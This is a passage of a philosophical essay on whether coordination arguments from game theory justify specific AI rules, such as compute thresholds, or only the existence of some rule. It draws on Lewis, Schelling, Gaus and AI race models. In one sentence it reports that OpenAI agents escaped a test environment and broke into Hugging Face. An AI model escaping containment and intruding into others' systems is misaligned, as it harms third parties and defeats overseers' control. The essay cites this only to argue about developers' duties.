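# Whether coordination arguments justify specific technical standards or only the existence of some standard

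## What a coordination argument claims

A coordination argument defends a rule by claiming that people need to follow a common one even though they disagree about which is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), David Hume used such arguments in the eighteenth century to explain property, promising and government, without supposing that anyone had ever signed a contract. Someone who wants a common rule for AI can argue in the same way. It is less clear whether the argument justifies a particular standard or only the existence of some standard.

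The stock example is which side of the road to drive on. Most drivers hardly care whether traffic keeps left or right, but they care a great deal about staying out of the oncoming lane. Article 10 of the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) requires the direction of traffic to be the same on all roads in a State, apart from some transit roads, while Article 1 leaves the choice of side to domestic law. A State that joins the treaty must therefore have a rule, but it may choose either side. An earlier treaty, the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1949), has the same requirement, that the side "shall be uniform in each country for all roads". Speed limits, by contrast, may differ by road and vehicle under the 1968 treaty, and States and their subdivisions may set them generally or locally.

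Rules for AI also contain numbers, such as compute thresholds. A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which an AI model, or its developer, comes under legal duties. These operations, abbreviated as FLOP, are the additions and multiplications that computers carry out to fit the model to its training data. A compute threshold is one kind of technical standard, which is a specification, measure or cut-off that fixes how people build, measure or test something, or when a duty begins to apply to it.

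Suppose legislators want certain duties to begin at a compute threshold but disagree about whether to set it at 10^25 operations, the figure in the European Union's AI Act, or 10^26, the figure in California's frontier AI law. A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would have these duties only under the lower threshold, so the choice matters to that developer and to anyone who thinks models of that size are dangerous. A legislator could defend 10^26 by pointing out that everyone needs to know where the line is, but this argument supports 10^25 equally well.

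### Three questions

A coordination argument tends to conflate three questions. The existence question is whether there should be a common rule on a matter. The selection question is which common rule people should adopt. The compliance question is whether people have reason to follow the rule that they or their legislature adopted, including those who preferred another.

These questions are easy to answer for the rule about which side of the road to drive on. There should be a rule, it hardly matters which, and a driver who ignores it will soon cause a collision. The example is simple, but it doesn't show how to answer the selection question when the choice matters.

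Here is the argument that many people find tempting in harder cases:

1. Everyone does better if all follow one rule on this matter than if each follows their own.
2. Rule R is a rule that all could follow.
3. So everyone should adopt rule R.

The argument supports 10^25 if R is 10^25, but its premises are equally true if R is 10^26, and then they support 10^26. A legislature cannot start the same duties at both numbers, so the argument must be flawed. Its premises support a weaker conclusion, that people should adopt some rule that all could follow. "We need a rule, so this rule" treats an answer to the existence question as an answer to the selection question, without a premise to justify that step.

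An argument for R in particular needs a further premise that is true of R and false of its rivals. For example, R might work better, people might already expect it because it stands out to all of them (a focal point), a fair vote might have picked it, or it might be the only proposal that every party can accept. These are reasonable premises, but each needs its own evidence, and the need for a common rule does not provide it.

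Similarly, a good reason to comply with a standard does not show that the standard was well chosen. American drivers have an excellent reason to keep right, and British drivers an equally good reason to keep left, because other drivers in their country do the same. Neither reason shows that either country picked the better side. A developer may likewise have good reason to organise its work around a threshold that its customers and regulators already rely on, whether or not the number was well chosen.

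The wording of the existence question also matters a great deal. Asking whether duties should begin at a common number of training operations assumes that training operations are the right thing to count. A legislature could instead set the threshold by spending or by a score on a test of dangerous capabilities. The fact that people who count compute should use the same number doesn't show that compute is the right measure.

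### Coordination problems and conventions

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), worked out the vocabulary that most later writers on coordination use. He took it from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

Two friends, A and B, want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's, and neither minds which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their situation in a table of payoffs, which are numbers for how much each person likes each outcome.

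| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A chooses a row and B chooses a column. The cell where they meet shows A's payoff first and B's second. If both go to Luigi's, they have dinner together and each gets 1. If A goes to Luigi's and B goes to Fabio's, each eats alone and gets 0.

Suppose both friends are at Luigi's. If A alone had gone to Fabio's, A would have got 0 instead of 1, and the same holds for B. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own choice. Dinner at Fabio's is an equilibrium for the same reason. In the table, the friends have a strong reason to end up in the same place and no reason to favour either restaurant. This is a case of pure coordination, in which everyone wants a common rule and no one minds which rule it is.

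Lewis defines a coordination problem as a situation in which two or more people must each make a choice, their interests mostly coincide, and there are at least two equilibria in which anyone who deviated alone would be worse off and nobody else would be better off. For example, a driver who keeps right wants the others to keep right as well. If there were only one such equilibrium, people who understood their situation and had no serious conflict would have little trouble finding it, and they would have nothing to choose between.

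A group has a convention when it keeps solving the same coordination problem in the same way. In Lewis's first definition, a regularity in people's behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. A later version in the book adds two conditions. All of this must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. There must also be another regularity that people would have wanted to follow if the others had followed it instead.

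Because of this last condition, philosophers describe conventions as arbitrary, but the word can be misleading. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents fell into the practice of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. Lewis notes that the person called could have rung back instead, or the older of the two, or whoever's name came first in the alphabet. Those rules would have been slightly less convenient, since the original caller at least knows where to find the number, but the inconvenience would have been small compared with the benefit of restoring the call.

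A convention can have merits, and sometimes everyone can see them. In another of Lewis's examples, two people can meet at any of three places, and a meeting is worth 1.5 to each of them at the first, 1.2 at the second and 1 at the third. The selection question is then easy to answer because both people like the first place best. Any of the three would have satisfied their need to meet, so that need alone is no reason to choose the first.

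The existence of a convention also does not show that it is a good one. Lewis borrows an example from Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch rabbits separately and eat badly, or catch a stag together and eat well. Once they all hunt rabbits, no one gains by hunting a stag alone. Lewis counts their rabbit hunting as a convention. Another philosopher, Seumas Miller, disagrees, because a rabbit hunter does not care whether the others hunt rabbits too. Either way, each hunter has good reason to keep hunting rabbits while the others do, even though all of them would be better off hunting a stag together.

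Lewis also shows how to tell this kind of reason apart from fear of the police. The highway patrol will fine an American who drives on the left, but drivers would keep right even without the patrol. If they expected everyone else to keep left, they would keep left too and risk the fine. Legal duties on AI developers might not pass this test, because a developer could want every rival to publish a safety plan but prefer not to publish its own.

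### When the parties prefer different rules

The two friends might instead have different tastes. A prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's, but each would rather eat together at the other's favorite than alone at their own. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
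|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In the top left cell both go to Luigi's, and A gets 2 while B gets 1. In the bottom right cell both go to Fabio's, and the payoffs are reversed. In the other two cells they miss each other and get nothing. Both meetings are still equilibria. If the friends are at Luigi's, B would prefer that they both be at Fabio's, but B controls only B's own choice, and going there alone would cut B's payoff from 1 to 0. This is coordination with conflict, in which everyone prefers a common rule to none but they rank the possible rules differently.

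B at Luigi's is in the same position as anyone who follows a standard after arguing for a different one. B has reason to be there, given that A is, and is better off than if they had failed to meet. But neither point addresses B's complaint that they should have gone to Fabio's. A cannot answer that complaint by pointing out that B needs to eat with A, because B already knows this and A needs to eat with B just as much.

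The table also shows how much a common choice is worth. Suppose each friend picks at random, going to their favourite restaurant two times in three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a further equilibrium of the game. They both turn up at Luigi's with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and both at Fabio's with the same probability, so they miss each other more often than they meet. A's average payoff is 2/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 = 2/3, and B's is the same. If they settle on one restaurant, even the friend who prefers the other gets 1, which is more than 2/3. This is a solid case for having a common choice, but it supports both restaurants equally.

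A coordination problem can contain some conflict, but Lewis required the differences between people's payoffs within any one cell to be small compared with some of the differences between cells. In his own example with clashing tastes, the largest difference within a cell is 0.5 and the largest between cells is 1.5. In the table above, the figures are 1 and 2. Lewis drew no sharp line, but his requirement implies that the more the parties care about which rule is adopted, compared with how much they care about having one, the weaker a coordination argument is.

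If 10^26 replaces Luigi's and 10^25 replaces Fabio's, the table describes two parties who would each accept either threshold in order to share one. Whether actual governments and developers are in that position is a question of fact. The argument depends heavily on the zeros in the table, which represent the assumption that choosing different thresholds is the worst outcome for both.

### Disagreement about what to do together

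The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses the term "circumstances of politics" for the wider predicament in which members of a group feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be. He draws conclusions from it about voting and the authority of law.

Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, argues that the felt need is the more fundamental of the two facts. People can often agree to disagree about a theory of justice, but not about what to do together, because they still have to do something.

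Latham-Gambi also separates disagreement from a conflict of interests. Two people who each want the last biscuit have a conflict, but they disagree only if each thinks he ought to have it. A payoff table does not record this difference, so the same score can represent different kinds of complaint. One party may give the 10^26 threshold a higher score because it would save money. Another may give it the same score because it believes the lower threshold would burden harmless models and make no one safer. The losing side's score of 1 may represent lost profit or a conviction that people will get hurt.

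Rules can also differ in more than their numerical thresholds. A licensing regime forbids an activity, such as training or releasing an AI model above a certain size, until an authority approves it. A reporting duty could apply from the same threshold, say 10^26 operations, but would let a developer go ahead once it had filed its report. Two people can therefore agree that powerful AI needs common rules and agree on the threshold without having settled whether developers should need a licence.

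## When a common rule is needed, and which rules qualify

The coordination argument's first premise, that everyone does better under one rule, is true of driving but may be false of a particular AI rule. Even where it is true, knowing which rule to follow may not be enough. Competitors who agree to hold back may also want proof that the others are doing so, or a penalty that keeps everyone, themselves included, from breaking the agreement.

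### Four kinds of situation

Choosing a format for incident reports is about as close as AI policy gets to choosing which side of the road to drive on. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. If officials used such a hotline to report that an AI model had broken into someone's computers, both sides would need to agree on what goes in which field and which time zone the times refer to. Hardly anyone minds which format they use, as long as both sides use the same one. This is pure coordination, but only while the discussion is about format. If someone proposes a field for the amount of computing power behind the model, developers who want to keep that figure secret will object.

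States that want a common compute threshold are more likely to face coordination with conflict. With one number, a developer that works in several states can keep one set of records. But a state that is home to small developers may prefer 10^26, while its neighbour, whose voters worry more about AI, prefers 10^25. If each would rather accept the other's number than have two different ones, they are like the two friends choosing between Luigi's and Fabio's.

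They may face the same problem again after agreeing on a number, because they must also agree on what counts towards it, such as whether to include a second round of training on a finished model. The legal theorist Bruno Celano saw disputes over the meaning of legal texts as a non-cooperative struggle. Ubertone (2026), in *Let's Agree to Disagree*, models that struggle as a battle of the sexes, the same game the friends play.

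The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are both about restraint. Suppose developers A and B can each hold back or race ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma, each gains by racing whatever the other does. Here is an example with fictional payoffs, A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races either way, B does the same, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. The premise is true here, since both would do better under a common rule of restraint. But even if A knows that B will keep the rule, A does better by breaking it. With a penalty of 2 for racing, A would get 2 by racing if B held back and −1 if B raced, so holding back would be better in both cases.

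In an assurance game, each will hold back if sure that the other will. Rousseau's hunters, who need each other to catch a stag, are in this position, so some writers call it a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a trust dilemma. They argue that it describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. These are their payoffs, again with A's first:

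| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If B races, A is better off racing too. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and both players prefer the first. They will fail to reach it only if they don't trust each other.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the stag hunt as easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma, because any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not vice versa. In a stag hunt, proof that one player is cooperating is enough to persuade the other to cooperate, but in a prisoner's dilemma it makes no difference. The paper adds that players who meet repeatedly can return favours and retaliate, which may make a prisoner's dilemma more like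 a stag hunt.

### Which game a slowdown would be

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that becomes necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, also stresses that the signatories did not ask for a slowdown now.

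Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits the assurance game equally well, since in both tables the players do better by holding back together and whoever holds back alone gets 0. The remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that pacing is "in everyone's interest" also fits both games. The games differ in what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals were slowing down, and the signatories did not say what they would do in that case.

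Some of what companies have done suggests an assurance game. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, cites this as a reason not to rely on the companies, and she may well be right. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would relax its requirements whatever its competitors did. If OpenAI means what it wrote, and would relax them only in response to a competitor, it is behaving like a player in an assurance game. Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security. A company that always gained by racing would not have paused even for a few weeks.

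Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is mostly a plan for an assurance game. He warns of a race to the bottom and proposes three steps. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with employee-like access, to check whether it keeps its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Their governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. If the evaluators can tell each company what the others are doing, companies that want to slow down together can do so. But Amodei also wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, so he presumably doubts that assurance will be enough for all of them.

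There are practical obstacles even if every company is willing. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. A joint slowdown is also an agreement between competitors, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law might prevent it. Companies in an assurance game could therefore still need a government's help, at least to get permission to agree.

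Researchers who model AI races get different games from different assumptions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds. In each round a company earns more by being unsafe, whether its rival is safe (2.4 instead of 1.0) or unsafe (2.0 instead of 0.6). Both companies also earn more when both are unsafe (2.0 each) than when both are safe (1.0 each), so a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma and gives them no reason to adopt a common safety rule. But unsafe development creates a risk that the winner will suffer a setback at the end of the race. A company that ignores this risk will conclude that it does not need a common rule.

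The size of the potential harm also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In this model, a mutual pause can become stable if the states consider catastrophe bad enough compared with the value of winning.

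A much simpler calculation, which borrows only the 15 percent, shows how this works. Suppose two evenly matched states compete for a prize worth 1. If both pause, each expects half of it. If either races, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them C. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, a lone racer wins the prize, and two racers have an even chance of winning it. Here is what one state can expect:

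| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If C is 1, racing against a paused rival is worth 0.7, more than the 0.5 from pausing too. Racing is also better against a racing rival, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If C is 3, racing against a paused rival is worth only 0.4, so the state would rather pause too. It would still race if its rival did, so this is an assurance game. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when C is about 2.3. Two governments could agree on everything else in the table and still disagree about C. If one thinks it is 1 and the other thinks it is 3, the first will race regardless, and the second will then race as well.

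Roussel and colleagues also describe a situation they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* places Amodei's plan here, because he wants the United States to slow down while keeping advanced chips from China. The writer objects that in the model, Subversion ends when the trailing state becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. But the capability gap is also a variable in the model, and a chip shortage would widen it. The writer's objection about verification is better. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one answering routine questions. If neither side can check on the other, an assurance game may end in a race even though both would prefer to pause.

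Some of the people whose agreement matters may not be in either game. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A government that expects to win may think it would lose more from a mutual slowdown than from a race, so the premise that every party prefers a mutual slowdown is false for that government. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, endorsed Amodei's call but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding capabilities from the public is a different rule from limiting the rate of progress.

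The 2026 proposals therefore best fit an assurance game, at least for the people who made them, but that does not determine what the common rule should be. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, have to begin by asking what "pacing" means. Amodei's second essay is more specific and includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, but such limits need a defence separate from the case for having a common rule.

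### Duties that do not depend on what others do

Some rules for AI can be justified without the premise that a common rule is needed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has a duty not to let its agents break into other people's computers, whether or not other developers secure their tests, and it would have that duty even if it were the only AI developer.

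Amodei takes a similar view of liability in his second essay. He writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. This argument rests on what developers owe the people they might hurt, so it would hold even if a developer gained nothing from a common rule.

Coordination may still matter for the details. "Reasonable care" is vague, and developers, courts and insurers might all want a common figure for how much testing is enough. But the purpose of that figure would be to protect people, so one too low to protect anyone would be a bad choice even if every developer followed it. The duty of reasonable care therefore helps to determine which figure to choose, which the need for a common figure cannot do alone.

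### Which rules everyone can accept

When people need a common rule, the next question is which rules would leave everyone better off. Suppose a legislature is considering two compute thresholds and a licence, and the parties are a large developer, a small developer and the public. The numbers below are fictional and only illustrate the structure of the argument.

| | Large developer | Small developer | Public |
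|---|---|---|---|
| No common rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^25 threshold | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 10^26 threshold | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Licence | 5 | −3 | 4 |

Every party does better under either threshold than with no common rule, so both thresholds are eligible. Although the large developer likes the licence best and the public prefers it to the 10^26 threshold, the licence is not eligible, because it would leave the small developer at −3.

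The coordination argument rules out the licence, but it doesn't settle which threshold to choose. The large developer and the public want 10^25, while the small developer wants 10^26. Each party can truthfully say that its preferred threshold is better for everyone than no rule, so they need some other way to choose, such as a fair vote.

Now suppose that the small developer does quite well without a common rule and gets 2 instead of 0. It would get only 1 under the 10^25 threshold, so that threshold is no longer eligible. Only the 10^26 threshold is, and the coordination argument does select a specific standard. If the small developer gets 5 without a common rule, it prefers that to everything on the list, and no rule is eligible. With the other two parties still at 0, the full set of possibilities is:

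| Small developer's payoff without a common rule | Eligible rules |
|---|---|
| Below −3 | Both thresholds and the licence |
| From −3 to just under 1 | Both thresholds |
| From 1 to just under 4 | The 10^26 threshold |
| 4 or more | None |

Coordination arguments can justify a specific standard when only one of the available rules is acceptable to everyone. But this endorsement is weaker than it may seem, because which rules are acceptable depends on how well each party does without a rule. When the small developer gets 2 without a rule, it would refuse the 10^25 threshold, so only 10^26 is eligible. The public then gets 3 instead of the 5 it would have had under 10^25, although the safety of AI models is the same in both versions of the example.

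### Gaus and Pincione on improving everyone's lot

The philosopher Gerald Gaus defends a demanding version of this test. In *The legal coordination game*, he starts from Waldron's point that people need to act together although they disagree about justice, and concludes that "the authority of law derives from its role in improving everyone's lot". In his reply, *Gaus on legal coordination* (2003), the legal philosopher Guido Pincione quotes that line and attributes a second requirement to Gaus, that coordination is legitimate only if no other outcome is Pareto-superior (better for someone and worse for no one).

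In the original example, the first requirement excludes the licence, because it makes the small developer worse off. The second requirement does not help to choose between the thresholds. Moving from 10^25 to 10^26 would hurt the large developer and the public, and moving back would hurt the small developer, so neither threshold is Pareto-superior to the other and both meet Gaus's requirements.

Pincione replies that judges and legislators should not move everyone to a new rule just because it is Pareto-superior, since the losses from switching may exceed the gains. Suppose a country already has the 10^25 threshold, with payoffs of 4, 1 and 5, and someone designs a simpler reporting form that would raise the small developer's payoff to 2 and change nothing else. The new version is Pareto-superior. But if switching lowers each party's payoff by 1, they end up with 3, 1 and 4, which leaves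 the small developer no better off and the other two worse off than under the old form.

This shows that people don't always have a reason to replace their current rule with one that is better in theory. It doesn't refute Gaus, because a defender could count the burden of switching as part of the new outcome, which would then no longer be Pareto-superior.

The requirement to improve everyone's lot raises a harder problem, because in a country of millions almost any law will leave someone worse off. If Gaus's test applies to each law separately, hardly any law will pass. The test is easier to pass if it applies to the legal system as a whole, and John Finnis, another legal philosopher, replies to complaints of this kind that the losers under one law gain under others. But then the test is much less useful for judging a particular compute threshold, because a legal system could improve everyone's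 lot and still contain a badly chosen threshold.

### Who counts, and compared with what

The result also depends on who counts as a party. If the small developer does not count, all three rules in the original example become eligible. The 10^26 threshold, the only eligible rule in one version of the example, is then the worst of the three for both remaining parties. Adding a party can never expand the set of eligible rules, because a new party can reject a rule but cannot overrule another party's rejection.

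This matters for standards that companies write for themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that passing laws takes time and that AI companies should meanwhile set standards together. Suppose they agree on a weak standard that gives each developer 5 and the public −2. The standard is eligible if only developers count, but ineligible if the public counts too. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, wants democratic processes to decide the pace of progress instead of individual companies. That would bring the public in, although treating the public as one group is a simplification, because a single score of 5 could be the average of many people who gain and some who lose.

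In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But a slowdown that keeps the companies in their present order would benefit the leader more than its challengers, so Amodei's support is weak evidence that the companies behind Anthropic would benefit too.

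Whether a common rule is an improvement also depends on what would apply without it. David Gauthier, a philosopher who tried to derive morality from rational bargaining, held that accepting the constraints of justice is rational only if, among other conditions, everyone would be worse off if all ignored them than if all kept them (Koons 1994). Many rules will look good compared with having no rules at all. But without a federal AI law, an American developer still has to deal with California's frontier AI law and with ordinary liability for the harm it does. Amodei would leave most state laws in place and make a federal law a minimum that states could exceed, so relief from differing state rules would not be one of its main benefits for developers.

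A government can also change the baseline to get the rule it wants. In the original example, the licence fails because the small developer would get −3. Suppose the government announces that it will ban small developers from training large models if the parties do not accept a common rule, which would leave this developer at −4. The licence is now eligible because −3 is better than −4, even though it is as bad for the small developer as it was before.

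A high baseline can be just as suspect. Suppose the small developer gets 5 without a common rule because it skips safety tests and leaves other people to bear the risk. If 5 is the baseline, the developer can veto every rule on the list and keep doing something it may have had no right to do. The baseline could instead be the payoff it would have if it already took reasonable care. If that is 2, the 10^26 threshold is eligible, and if it is 0, both thresholds are. But people can't choose this baseline until they agree on what developers owe to others, and the need for a common rule does not settle that.

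## Obvious choices and precedent

Even when everyone agrees on a baseline, more than one rule may be eligible, and people still have to choose the same one. Sometimes they do this without discussing which rule is better, because one is obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such cases in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and called the obvious option a focal point.

### How a focal point works

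Suppose two students in Chicago must each go to either the Sears Tower, a world-famous skyscraper, or the little-known AT&T Building across the street. They cannot talk to each other, and each gets $100 if they go to the same building and nothing if they don't. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, asked people to imagine this situation, and about 90 percent chose the Sears Tower. Two respondents picked at random would meet 82 percent of the time.

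On Schelling's account, both students know that the Sears Tower is the famous building, and each knows that the other knows it. Each therefore expects the other to go there. Since they are paid only if they meet, this expectation gives each a reason to go there too.

When the payoffs are equal, each student should go wherever the other is more likely to be, so even a slight expectation about where the other will go is enough to decide between the buildings. This can be a reason to choose the Sears Tower even if it isn't a better place to meet. If both students had just read a guidebook that recommended the AT&T Building for meeting strangers, they should probably go there instead.

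Round numbers can stand out in a similar way. A legislator guessing which compute threshold a neighbouring state will adopt would do better to choose 10^26 than 8.3 × 10^25. But 10^25 is just as round as 10^26, so roundness can rule out many less round numbers without settling legislators' actual disagreement.

### Precedent and announcements

Precedent can also provide the cue. Suppose the two friends from the restaurant example ate at Luigi's last Friday because Fabio's was closed. This Friday both restaurants are open and the friends can't reach each other. Luigi's is still the obvious place to go, even though the original reason for choosing it no longer applies. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review of the evidence, lists precedent and accidental agreement among the cues Schelling had in mind.

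A precedent can suggest more than one rule. A might conclude from last Friday that they eat at Luigi's, while B concludes that they take turns and that it is now Fabio's turn. They will then miss each other even though both tried to follow precedent. In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, Van Elten and Penczynski (2019) had players explain their choices in a series of similar games, and taking turns was one of the rules that players proposed. A legislator looking for a precedent on compute thresholds faces the simpler problem that the European Union and California have set different ones.

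An official announcement can give people a cue where they had none. At a traffic light, a driver facing red who expects the other car to go will stop to avoid a crash, whether or not she thinks the other driver deserves to go first. Similarly, a government can help developers who want to use the same compute threshold by publishing one. Each developer needs to hear the announcement and expect the others to have heard it and to act on it.

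This works only if people want to do what the others do, so announcing that everyone should hold back would not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

### When the payoffs are slightly unequal

Schelling thought focal points would also work when people disagree about which option is best, provided they care much more about coordinating than about getting their favourite. He expected rational players to "discipline" themselves to accept the smaller share if the focal point assigned it to them, as Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*.

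Crawford and colleagues tested this by changing the payoffs in the Chicago game. If both players went to the Sears Tower, Player 1 got $100 and Player 2 got $101. If both went to the AT&T Building, the payoffs were reversed. Only about 60 percent of people now chose the Sears Tower, even though a one-dollar difference seems trivial when $100 is at stake.

The dollar barely changes how confident a player needs to be that the other will choose the Sears Tower. Player 1 does better there if the chance of finding Player 2 is above 101/201, or 50.2 percent, compared with 50 percent when the payoffs were equal. The cue is as visible as before and the reason to follow it is almost as strong, so the main change is in what the players expect of each other.

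That version was hypothetical, so Crawford and colleagues also ran one for real money, in which players chose between the letters X and Y. X was meant to be the more obvious choice. These are the results, with Player 1's payoff first:

| Payoffs if both choose X | Payoffs if both choose Y | Player 1s who chose X | Player 2s who chose X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
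| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of players would match, which would have been 50 percent if everyone had tossed a coin. A difference of ten cents left the players worse off than if they had ignored the letters and chosen at random. The instructions, which appear in the web appendix to *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, told them that matching was in both players' interest, so they knew the aim of the game.

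Players failed in opposite ways depending on the size of the difference. Most chose the option the other player preferred when the difference was ten cents, but their own favourite when it was a dollar or more. Crawford and colleagues explain this with level-k theory, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-1 player guesses what the other would do on instinct and picks the best reply to that, while a level-2 player picks the best reply to a level-1 player.

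Suppose that level-1 players think the other player has a 52 percent chance of choosing the option that pays that other player more. In the ten-cent game, Player 1 expects 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 from X, Player 2's favourite, and 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45 from Y, and so chooses X. Player 2 reasons in the same way and chooses Y, so both get nothing. In the one-dollar game, Player 1 expects 0.48 × $6 = $2.88 from Y, which is more than the $2.60 from X. Both players now choose their own favourites and again get nothing.

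The explanation holds only if the guess is between about 50.5 and 54.5 percent, which is a narrow range. For more direct evidence of how people reason, Van Elten and Penczynski put 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg into teams of two and studied the messages they wrote to persuade their teammates to accept a proposed choice. The chance of a match was 93 percent when the payoffs were equal, 49 percent when they differed slightly, and about 50 percent when they differed more.

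Three assistants then classified the messages. When the payoffs were equal, 48 of the 56 messages that might have involved thinking about the other team's choice assumed that people would be drawn to the letter X. When the payoffs differed slightly, only 9 of 92 such messages did, and 70 assumed that people would be drawn to their own higher payoff. One student, whose team did slightly better under X, wrote that "for 4ct one can also give in". The student expected the other team to think so too, and so chose X.

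This supports the idea that once people have different favourites, they think about who will give way instead of which option is obvious.

### Higher stakes, hidden payoffs and fair compromises

Perhaps the players would have tried harder with more money at stake. Some people might similarly argue that the dangers of AI are so great that governments will surely converge on a common rule. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether higher stakes help people coordinate, with 288 students at the University of East Anglia. Each student played once, by putting a piece of paper marked A or B into an envelope. A was supposed to be the obvious choice because it comes first in the alphabet.

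| Equal payoffs | Chance of a match | Unequal payoffs | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.50 each | 74.6% | £0.50 and £0.60 | 49.7% |
| £5 each | 71.6% | £5 and £6 | 50.0% |
| £15 each | 95.8% | £15 and £18 | 49.7% |

When the payoffs were equal, raising them to £15 made almost everyone choose A. Higher stakes made no difference when the payoffs were unequal, and the players did no better than if they had chosen at random.

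This isn't quite a test of Schelling's condition, because the difference between the payoffs grew along with the stakes, from 10 pence to £3. Parravano and Poulsen note that comparing £15 and £16 with £5 and £6 could separate the effect of the stakes from that of the difference. But coordination still collapsed in the ten-cent game, where the difference was only 2 percent of the payoff, so it would be unwise to count on large stakes to solve the problem.

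Another possible objection is that people outside a laboratory rarely know exactly what an agreement is worth to the other side, so they might notice the conflict less and pay more attention to the obvious choice. Isoni and colleagues tested this with a game that looks more like bargaining. Two players sit at opposite ends of a virtual table with two discs on it, and each claims the discs they want. If both claim the same disc, neither gets anything. When each player has a different disc closer to them, the obvious solution is for each to take the nearer one.

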